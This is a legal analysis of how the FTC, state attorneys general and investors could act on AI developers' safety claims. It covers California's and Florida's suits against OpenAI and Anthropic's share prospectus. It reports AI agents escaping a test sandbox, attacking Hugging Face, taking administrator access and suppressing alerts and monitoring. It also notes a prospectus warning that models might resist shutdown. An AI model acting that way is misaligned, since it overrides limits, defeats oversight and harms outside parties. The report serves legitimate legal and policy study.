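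Anthropic might also claim that the government is punishing it for its opinions. UA.News reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has presented himself as an advocate of safer AI, which has caused disagreements with the Trump administration. But the investigation also covers OpenAI and others, so Anthropic would need evidence that the FTC treated it differently.

### A Commission of two votes

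Whether the FTC brings a case depends heavily on Ferguson. He and Mark Meador cast the only votes when the agency began a study of personalised pricing on 28 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026).

Ferguson has generally opposed acting before harm occurs. He told a House committee that "we address problems as they arise" (The Record, *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*). In September, an FTC official said of the AI companies, "We're not telling them to stop" (Constantin, 2026, *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*). Ferguson also said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both new rules and an exemption from antitrust law, because the combination could protect them from competitors (The Indian Express,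 *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

Ferguson could bring a deception case against an AI developer while still opposing new safety regulation. The FTC would have to decide only whether the company had told the truth about its own precautions, not how safe its models should be.

However, a later Commission might set a settlement aside. The FTC has already done this with its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) describes this as the agency's first action under a White House directive to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", and notes that the FTC seldom reopens an order unless the company asks. A developer that accepted a twenty-year order in 2027 could reasonably hope that a friendlier Commission would set it aside after the next presidential election.

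### Could the FTC enforce the accord?

ABC News reported that President Trump called the September accord "morally" binding and that House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary. Neither description rules out FTC enforcement, since the privacy policies that the FTC enforced were also voluntary.

Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the accord with the agreements that the federal committee on foreign investment negotiates. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, enforceable, and possible to monitor. He concluded that the accord leaves others to create such conditions. The administration has not assigned anyone to do so. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, with Ferguson among its leaders, but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gives it a role in enforcing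 the pledge. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the group is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

The FTC could not base a deception case over the July 2026 break-ins on the accord, because the companies had not yet signed it. It would need later conduct, such as a signatory's failure to appoint any outside auditor. It would also need a statement to consumers, and Mark Zuckerberg may have made one for Meta. In a post that The Western Journal reproduced, he wrote that the leaders of every major American lab had "committed to implementing robust internal controls and multiple layers of audits and reviews". He added that this should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended.

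The post is better evidence than the accord in several respects. It leaves out the accord's phrase "we believe each company should", it is addressed to the public, and it connects the audits to whether the product works, which customers care about. If Meta still had no outside auditor after a year or two, the FTC could base its case on the post and use the accord only to show what "audits" meant. The post would be much weaker evidence against the other signatories, because Zuckerberg does not speak for them.

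### The untested model

In the running example, a company publishes the sentence "outside experts will test every new frontier model before release", then releases a model that no outsider has tested. The FTC could sue, and would have a good case if the sentence was on a page meant for customers and still there on release day. The promise is express and leaves little room for interpretation. The agency could demand the company's testing records, then ask METR and other evaluators whether they had seen the model.

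The main dispute would be over materiality. The FTC could rely on its presumption that express advertising claims matter to customers, but the company would try to rebut it. The FTC could find some support in an Associated Press-NORC poll that CBS News cited, in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people can hold those views and still choose a chatbot for its price or its answers, so the FTC would need direct evidence that outside testing affected their choice.

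If the sentence appeared only in a document signed at the White House, the case would be much weaker, because the FTC would lose most of the benefit of the presumption.

A successful case would probably end in an order barring further false claims about testing, with no fine and little prospect of refunds. But the FTC could also require the company to tell existing customers that no outsider had tested the model, which might well lead a bank or hospital to reconsider its contract.

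## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the other state cases

Many states can fine a company for its first deception, which the FTC can rarely do. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, while the federal investigation was still under way. He accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it develops and tests its models, and of testing them so carelessly that it put the public in danger. No court has ruled on either accusation.

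### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped the company's test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and allegedly involved some 700 agents, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

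OpenAI does not deny that the attack happened. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend more on safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The dispute is about whether the company should have foreseen the attack and whether its public statements about its testing matched what it did.

California also alleges a wider pattern. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher figure than it had disclosed publicly. These are self-reported incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

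Other states have shown interest in the attack but have not sued over it. Fifteen states have demanded more information from OpenAI, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office.

### The assurances that California calls misleading

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* begins with several assurances that OpenAI allegedly gave its customers and the public. Most are about its monitoring and its sandboxes, the sealed environments where it tests models. The table compares these assurances with the conduct the state alleges.

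| Assurance attributed to OpenAI | Conduct alleged by California | Room for argument |
|---|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Little, because logs can disprove "constant" |
| It monitored its models robustly | It learned of the attack from the victim, days later | Some, because "robust" has no agreed measure |
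| Its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out | Agents broke out and attacked other companies | Depends on whether OpenAI promised a result or described a design |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left out or removed protections while training and experimenting | A good deal, because "appropriate" may be puffery |

The table and the opening of the complaint both paraphrase these assurances, and the original wording could decide the case. "We monitor every agent at all times" is a factual claim that one unwatched agent would disprove, whereas "We invest heavily in monitoring" could be true even of a company that missed the whole attack. The state would also have to show when and where OpenAI made each statement, since a promise of better monitoring made in August could not have misled anyone about the tests in July.

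The evidence on monitoring looks strongest. NPR reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the company also disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

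The first eight paragraphs of the complaint do not mention the White House or Seoul commitments, OpenAI's safety framework or its 2025 memorandum with the attorney general. The caption cites two laws, neither of which is SB 53. NPR, the Associated Press and International Business Times UK do not report that the state relies on the voluntary commitments. The case appears to depend mainly on OpenAI's own statements. This may be sensible, because a specific claim about a sandbox is easier to disprove than a pledge to give "significant attention" to cyber risks.

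California alleges that OpenAI broke its "own internal policies". Breaking a private rule doesn't by itself deceive anyone, but the rule could show that the company knew which precautions it needed, and that it lacked them when it assured the public they were in place. If the same rule appeared in OpenAI's published framework, breaking it might also violate SB 53.

### Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent

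California's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, in section 17200 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The law protects consumers as well as competing businesses. It prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, so the state needs to prove only one of the three.

Only the fraudulent branch requires a misleading statement or omission. A practice is fraudulent here if it is likely to deceive members of the public. As under the federal deception test, the state does not have to prove intent or loss, so this is much easier to prove than ordinary fraud.

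Under the unlawful branch, a court can treat a business practice as unfair competition if it violates almost any other statute. Such a claim usually doesn't depend on a public promise, but a claim based on SB 53 would if the state alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its published framework. Because the state alleges that OpenAI allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems, it could also rely on California's statute on unauthorised computer access. But that statute is aimed mainly at people who act knowingly, and OpenAI would reply that nobody at the company had chosen to attack Hugging Face.

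The unfair branch requires neither a false promise nor a violation of another law. California courts have never settled on one test for it in consumer cases. Some weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness, some ask whether it conflicts with a policy in a specific law, and others use the federal unfairness test. Under the first test, California could argue that running dangerous models in a weak sandbox was unfair even if OpenAI had never published anything about safety.

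The state could therefore win even if the judge finds all of OpenAI's assurances too vague. But a win on the unfair branch would establish little about voluntary commitments, because the same reasoning would apply to a developer that had made none.

### How $2,500 becomes a large sum

California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It has named two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, along with 100 unidentified "Does" whom it could name later. In a separate complaint against Hyundai, the California Attorney General's Office described such penalties as mandatory for each act of unfair competition, so a judge who finds a violation can choose the amount but cannot waive the penalty.

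The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted once, the two named defendants would together owe at most $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But courts can count misleading statements by the number of times they reached the public. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations.

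By the same method, a misleading page about sandboxes that reached 100,000 Californians could cost each defendant up to $250 million. A judge would probably set a lower amount, because the law requires judges to consider factors such as the seriousness of the conduct, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's wealth. OpenAI's statements could still cost it far more than the incidents themselves.

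NPR reported that California is seeking damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties and "equitable relief", meaning court orders based on fairness. International Business Times UK reports that the equitable relief includes returning money obtained through unfair competition and surrendering the profits from it. Few people subscribe to ChatGPT because of how OpenAI isolates its research models, so it would be difficult to trace profits to an assurance about that isolation.

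A court order could matter more than the money. The suit would force OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). A judge who found only deception might just order the company to stop making the false claims. If the judge also found the testing itself unfair, there would be a better reason to change how OpenAI tests. The order would still have to be specific, because OpenAI could object to a demand for "adequate safeguards" much as LabMD objected to the FTC's order.

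### Testing as a public nuisance

The second claim is public nuisance, which is older than consumer law. California law defines a nuisance broadly to include anything that harms health or interferes with people's comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. Under section 3494 of the Civil Code, which the complaint cites, authorised public officials can have a public nuisance abated (ended).

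To win, the state would have to show that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's rights. Courts usually judge reasonableness by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct. California argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any value unsafe testing has.

The nuisance claim does not require a promise, and it would be almost the same if OpenAI had said nothing about its sandboxes. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings could still help the state show that the company understood the danger.

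California has used public nuisance law against large companies before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court upheld liability for paint manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The manufacturers later settled for $305 million. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious. Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 because it did not think nuisance law covered the marketing and sale of a lawful product.

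The claim against OpenAI is more traditional than either of those in that it concerns what the company's own experiments did to outsiders, not what customers did with a product they had bought. It resembles a claim against a factory that leaks chemicals into a river. But such a leak affects everyone downstream, whereas Hugging Face is one company and could sue on its own behalf. To show harm to the public, the state will have to rely on the other incidents and on the risk of future attacks, for instance on hospitals and power grids.

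That risk must also be ongoing if the claim seeks to end it. California alleges that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents, so nobody outside the company knows how large the problem is. The allegation may persuade a judge to let the case proceed to the stage where OpenAI must hand over documents, but it could not replace proof at trial.

### Nike's letters about its factories

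The claim over misleading assurances also raises the question of whether OpenAI was contributing to public debate or engaging in commercial speech, which the First Amendment does not protect if it is misleading. The leading California decision on this distinction is *Kasky v. Nike*, which concerned Nike's public statements about working conditions in the factories that made its products.

In the 1990s critics accused Nike's contractors in Asia of underpaying and abusing their workers. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. It claimed, among other things, that the workers received at least the legal minimum wage and were protected from physical abuse. Marc Kasky, an activist in San Francisco, sued in 1998 under California's Unfair Competition Law and false advertising law, alleging that these claims were false. He didn't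 allege that he had lost money, because the law then let anyone sue on behalf of the general public.

Nike argued that it had been taking part in a debate about globalisation, and two lower courts agreed. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three. It considered three things:

1. The speaker was a business that sold goods or services.
2. The audience consisted of actual or potential customers, or of people likely to influence them, such as reporters.
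3. The content consisted of factual claims about the company's own products or operations, made to promote sales.

The court treated Nike's statements as commercial speech because they met all three conditions, even though they also answered critics on a matter of public concern. The dissenting judges thought this was unfair to companies, because their critics could speak under much looser rules.

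The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in June 2003 without deciding the constitutional question. The parties settled that September, and Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a group that monitors factories. No court decided whether Nike's claims were false.

*Kasky* still binds the San Francisco court that will hear California's case, and it addresses a natural objection for OpenAI to raise, that its customers buy access to finished products and have no stake in how it contains experimental models. One of the two models involved in the July attack had not been released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. But *Kasky* concerned Nike's statements about working conditions in its shoe factories, and those conditions did not affect how the shoes fit. The court accepted that a company might describe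 its conduct to keep customers who care about it.

The requirement that a statement promote sales is more open to argument. A safety report released with a new model is fairly similar to Nike's letters, but an academic paper on monitoring methods is not. A company could more easily defend the phrase "we believe each company should" in the White House accord, because an opinion about how AI companies in general should behave is not a factual claim about the company's own operations.

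*Kasky* may also make it easier to use statements from the 2023 White House ceremony. The companies formally made their commitments to the government, but the ceremony was a press event, and the audience in *Kasky* included reporters who might pass a message on to customers. A plaintiff would still have to show that the company was trying to promote sales rather than satisfy the president.

### Private suits after 2004

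Kasky could not bring the same suit now. In November 2004, California voters approved Proposition 64, which limits private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to people who have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. The change did not restrict the attorney general, and only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties under the law.

Some customers can still sue. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks falsely labelled "Made in U.S.A.", the California Supreme Court held that people who would not have bought the locks without the label had lost money, even if the locks worked perfectly. Someone who paid for a chatbot because its maker promised outside testing could make the same argument.

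But a plaintiff would have to show that the promise influenced the purchase, and a lawyer might struggle to find many subscribers who could honestly do so. A hospital that asked about testing before signing a contract would be a better plaintiff, though it could probably also sue for breach of contract.

### OpenAI's reply and its likely defences

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the leading developers had found in their own systems. He added that the company had published technical and independent reports on the July attack and strengthened its safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

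Being singled out is rarely a defence, because a prosecutor may begin with one company. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta had also said in September that his office was examining Anthropic. The argument that OpenAI was singled out could help it show that even a careful developer can lose control of an agent, since NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have found similar intrusions by their own systems. But it could also hurt OpenAI, because a problem common among developers is easier to foresee, unless the others discovered theirs only after July.

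OpenAI will probably argue that words such as "robust" and "appropriate" in the alleged assurances are puffery. It made a similar argument after a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused it in February 2026 of breaking its safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). But a court would judge an ambiguous statement from the audience's point of view, so OpenAI could not rely only on the meaning it intended.

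OpenAI might add that it had openly warned about dangerous AI agents, so no reasonable person would have thought its tests were free of risk. This is a fair defense of a general claim that the company was "safe", but a poor defense of a claim of constant oversight, because warning that agents are dangerous does not tell people that nobody is monitoring them.

The safeguards OpenAI has added since July may persuade a judge that a sweeping order is unnecessary, but they would not cancel penalties for earlier violations. OpenAI's best argument against the nuisance claim is probably that the state is trying to regulate a whole field of research through a doctrine meant for more local and tangible harms.

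International Business Times UK reported on 17 November that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published the following weekend, mentions no ruling or motion.

### Florida and the chatbot suits

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI when California filed its case, according to the Associated Press. Those states allege that ChatGPT harmed children and deceived adults by giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia, and coaching people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI answered in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

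These claims concern how a released product affected its users. They avoid the hardest part of a frontier safety case, which is showing that customers cared about the promise, because a parent choosing a chatbot for a child obviously cares whether it encourages self-harm. Winning such a case would prove little about a promise to test whether models can help with biological weapons, although a ruling on whether "safe" is puffery could matter to both kinds of case. Arkansas's case is closer to California's because the relief it seeks also covers advanced testing and self-improving models.

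Florida sued on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office is also mostly about chatbots, and includes allegations that ChatGPT advised people who went on to commit murder or suicide. The state brought ten counts. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance. Unlike California, Florida is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

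But Florida also relies on promises about frontier safety. It alleges that OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI and delivered only 1% to 2%. It also cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which allegedly required extensive evaluation by experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of months to launch it a day before a Google release, and Altman overruled staff who asked for more time.

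The deception count incorporates the paragraphs describing the computing pledge and the framework, but does not list either as a separate false statement. Its most closely related allegation is that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT "goes through adequate safety testing". OpenAI would answer that "adequate" is a matter of opinion. It could also argue that the framework's requirements for high-risk systems did not apply, because it had rated GPT-4o as only a medium risk.

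The statements Florida cites about safety being "core" to OpenAI's mission are even weaker evidence of a broken promise. The state will have a much better case if it can prove that the company advertised months of testing but did only a week than if the advertising merely called ChatGPT safe.

Florida can ask for up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, four times California's maximum. A violation counts as wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive. Florida also wants the court to declare the marketing and distribution of ChatGPT a public nuisance, EPIC reports. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool with hundreds of millions of legitimate users and that it works continuously on its safeguards, according to Action News Jax.

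Florida's negligence count alleges that OpenAI voluntarily assumed a duty of care when it chose to sell ChatGPT in the state. On that theory, the company would be liable for carelessness that caused harm, even if it had not broken a promise.

### The untested model in a Californian court

If the company in the running example were based in California, the attorney general could sue it under the fraudulent branch of the Unfair Competition Law over its sentence about outside testing. The suit would have a good chance of succeeding if the sentence was still on a page for customers when the company released the untested model. *Kasky* would help the attorney general answer a free speech defence, because the sentence describes the company's own operations.

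If the company had removed the sentence before the release, the state would need to show that the sentence was misleading while it was online. The state could do so with evidence that executives never intended to pay for outside tests. A sincere plan that they later abandoned would be harder to challenge under this branch.

A claim under the unfair branch would be less likely to succeed. Skipping a test has no obvious victim until the model hurts someone, so a judge who had to weigh the conduct's harm against its usefulness would find little harm to consider. A nuisance claim would face the same difficulty, whether or not the developer had promised to run the test.

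The main difference from a federal case is that California could immediately seek penalties for a first offence, up to $2,500 per violation. If 10,000 customers in the state had seen the page, the maximum might be $25 million. A subscriber who could prove that the promise led them to pay might recover some of the subscription price, but could not collect the penalties.

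## Safety statements to investors: Anthropic's prospectus

When a developer sells shares, it makes safety claims to investors, who can sue without waiting for an attorney general to act. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement, the disclosure document a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. It published the document, which includes the prospectus for buyers, on 26 October and amended it on 2 November.

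Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they opened on Nasdaq the next day at $111.50, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and six technology companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares privately. In September, OpenAI was in the earlier stages of its own IPO process, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It is not known to have published a registration statement since.

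### What the filing tells investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". Its directors must therefore balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the prospectus mentions this "Company Purpose" 42 times but says the company cannot assure investors that it will achieve it.

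The warnings are much more detailed. The risk factors section, which covers what could reduce the value of the shares, takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages. SpaceX, which went public in June, had 38 pages of risk factors (Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic warns that its models might "resist shutdown" or gain access to other companies' systems, and that it might develop new models too quickly to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also warns that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model (The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*).

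In the filing, Anthropic also discloses the FTC's investigation and reports that models escaped testing (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). It adds that its views on safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

The company promises less about slowing down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi understood the filing to mean that Anthropic will admit embedded outside evaluators but will not "pace" AI development unless the rest of the industry does too. He also thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

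Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is separate from its prospectus. In force since 8 July, it provides for risk reports and external review, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the Effective Altruism Forum about an earlier version, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. Investors can hardly claim they were misled when a company uses a power it openly reserved, but that power does not excuse false statements about the company's current practices.

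### Section 11 and Rule 10b-5

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if its registration statement contains an untrue statement of material fact, or omits a material fact that the law required it to include or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was careless. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they prove that they investigated properly.

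Under Section 11, buyers can recover only losses below the offering price of $83 a share. Suppose Anthropic's shares fell to $60 after investors learned that a safety claim in the prospectus was false. A buyer could claim up to $23 a share, whether they had paid $83 or $111.50. For all 980 million shares in the offering, the maximum would be about $22.5 billion, although the company could reduce it by proving that part of the fall had another cause. If the price never fell below $83, buyers would have no damages to claim.

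Many buyers may be unable to sue under Section 11. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the section protects only people who can trace their shares to the registration statement they are challenging. In most first offerings this is easy for several months, because existing shareholders have agreed not to sell and every share on the market comes from the offering. But Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, The Tech Portal reports. An investor who bought on Nasdaq that day might have bought an employee's share, and brokers' records rarely show which shares came from the offering. Investors who bought directly from the underwriters can trace their shares.

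Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, prohibits fraud in connection with the purchase or sale of any security. It covers statements made anywhere, including on websites and in interviews, and applies to both private and public sales. The six companies that bought Anthropic shares privately could sue under it, and so could investors in OpenAI while it remains unlisted. Private buyers on this scale would normally also negotiate written assurances, and could sue for breach of contract if those proved false.

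But a private plaintiff must prove more under this rule, including that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused a financial loss. The complaint must set out facts that strongly suggest the company had that state of mind, before the plaintiff can demand the company's documents. A developer's safety records are mostly confidential, so an investor might need a whistleblower or a regulator's findings to find such facts.

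Reliance, however, is much easier to prove than in a consumer case. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let investors in an efficient public market presume that they had relied on a company's public statements, because the share price reflects those statements. A pension fund could therefore sue over a misleading safety page that none of its managers had read. Someone who buys shares in a private sale gets no such presumption and would have to show that the statement influenced the purchase.

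### Forecasts without the usual shelter

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects most listed companies from private suits over forward-looking statements if they label the statements as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that they knew the statements were false. This protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic cannot rely on it for plans and predictions in its prospectus.

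Even so, not every abandoned plan in the prospectus would create liability. Courts had already developed a similar doctrine, under which specific warnings can protect a company from liability for a forecast, and it still applies to initial public offerings. Under Section 11, courts also judge a registration statement by the facts on the day it took effect. A company that sincerely planned in November to have outsiders test its next model, and abandoned the plan the following summer, did not make a false statement in November. Whether it must then correct or update what it said is a separate question.

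A plan can still be misleading from the start. If the company had no budget for outside testing, or had already decided to exempt its next model, its prospectus would imply something false about the company at the time. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). It held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company omits facts about the basis for that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the statement. The statement "We believe our safeguards are adequate" might therefore be actionable if the company's security team had just reported the opposite.

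Investors might use *Omnicare* to challenge Anthropic's most dramatic warning, that advanced AI "could" pose catastrophic or existential risks, on the grounds that "could" is too mild for the odds its chief executive has given. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. But Amodei gave his estimate in public, so the company would argue that investors already knew it. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus that people inside the company share the concern.

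### When a safety statement is more than a slogan

Investors have sued over broken safety promises after several industrial disasters. Other investors have sued companies for violating their own codes of conduct, usually with less success.

| Company | Wording at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Massey Energy | A lower rate of injuries than the industry average | Judge let the case proceed; $265 million settlement |
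| BP | A new safety system was in place across its operations | Judge let some claims proceed; $175 million settlement covered only statements after the spill |
| Vale | "Strictest international practices"; every dam certified stable | $55.9 million settlement with the SEC |
| Hewlett-Packard | A code of ethics and executives' praise for it | Dismissed; appeal failed in 2017 |
| Cigna | "Policies and procedures" for compliance; "significant resources" | Dismissed; appeal failed in 2019 |

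Massey owned the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, where an explosion killed 29 miners in April 2010. The company had repeatedly told investors that safety came first and published an injury rate that compared well with the rest of the industry. Investors alleged that the true rate was higher and that inspectors had cited its mines for serious violations. Massey argued that its statements were puffery, but in 2012 a federal judge disagreed and refused to dismiss the case. The claim that safety came first would have been weak evidence alone, but Massey had supported it with the published injury rate.

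After an explosion at its Texas City refinery in 2005, BP promised to reform and told investors about a new safety management system it was introducing in the Gulf of Mexico and elsewhere. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in April 2010, investors alleged that BP had not disclosed that the system did not apply to rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it advertised a testing programme without disclosing that it left out models used only inside the company.

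But investors who bought BP shares before the explosion never won the right to sue as a group. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that their method of calculating losses would not work for everyone, because some might have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. The $175 million settlement went to people who bought after the explosion, when BP was understating how much oil was leaking. This is a serious obstacle for a case about AI safety. If a developer's model caused a disaster, most of the fall in its share price might be due to the disaster itself, and investors would have to separate out the part due to learning that its safety claims were false.

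The SEC did not face that difficulty in its case against Vale, a Brazilian mining company, because it does not have to prove that investors lost money. A Vale dam collapsed at Brumadinho in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that the company had manipulated safety audits and obtained false certificates while telling investors in its sustainability reports that all its dams were stable. Those reports were voluntary, much like AI developers' safety pages. Vale settled in 2023.

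Hewlett-Packard's case was about its chief executive, Mark Hurd, who resigned in 2010 after an internal investigation found that he had broken the company's code of ethics. He had submitted inaccurate expense reports that concealed a relationship with a contractor. The federal appeals court for California and other western states held that the code was "inherently aspirational". The code set out how employees should behave and did not claim that they always did. The court also thought it would be unfair to punish a company for adopting a code when securities rules practically required one.

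Cigna, a health insurer, had told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare rules and expected to keep spending significant resources on compliance. In 2016, regulators temporarily barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers because of serious failings. In *Singh v. Cigna*, the federal appeals court in New York called these statements to investors generic. The court said Cigna's description of the rules as complex and changing suggested caution rather than confidence.

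The New York court contrasted Cigna's statements with those of JinkoSolar, a Chinese maker of solar panels, whose 2010 prospectus described its pollution-control equipment and teams that monitored waste 24 hours a day. Investors alleged that the equipment was already failing. In 2014 the same court had let their suit proceed because such detail would reassure a reader that pollution was under control. The statements in JinkoSolar's prospectus are the closest to what an AI developer might write about monitoring its models.

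The successful claims therefore tend to involve a present fact that someone can check, such as an injury rate, the scope of a safety system or a certificate. Massey and BP were also answering doubts that investors already had about their safety, whereas Cigna's compliance policies were not a reason to buy its shares. Courts are supposed to judge a statement by what it meant when the company made it, but a disaster leads to investigations and leaked documents that plaintiffs need as evidence. Without a disaster, it may be much harder to prove that a statement about AI safety was false.

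By this test, most of Anthropic's general language would be puffery. "Commitment to AI safety and responsibility" resembles Hewlett-Packard's code, and there is no agreed measure of "strongest safeguards", a phrase in the headline of City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Vale's "strictest international practices" was nearly as vague, but the SEC could pair it with a false claim about certificates. Anthropic also supported its claim with a checkable statement, that it tests its models for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the prospectus also mentions programmes that restrict some uses to trusted customers, and a court could decide whether those programmes exist.

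A developer's safety framework falls between an ethics code and JinkoSolar's description of its equipment. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish such a framework, so they could make the same argument as Hewlett-Packard, that investors should not sue over a compulsory document. That argument would be reasonable for a framework's general principles but much weaker for a statement that a named team runs specified tests before every release.

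### A warning about something that has already happened

Long lists of risks protect companies because they make it harder for investors to claim that nobody warned them. But a warning that something "could" happen may mislead if it has already happened. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data and that this could harm its business, although it already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had improperly obtained such data.

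In 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, let investors sue over that warning. It held that Facebook had presented the misuse as hypothetical when it had already occurred, and that this could mislead investors even though Facebook did not yet know whether its business would suffer. One of the three judges dissented on this point. Facebook argued that nobody reads a warning about the future as a claim about the past. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding it, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling still binds federal trial courts in California, where Anthropic is based.

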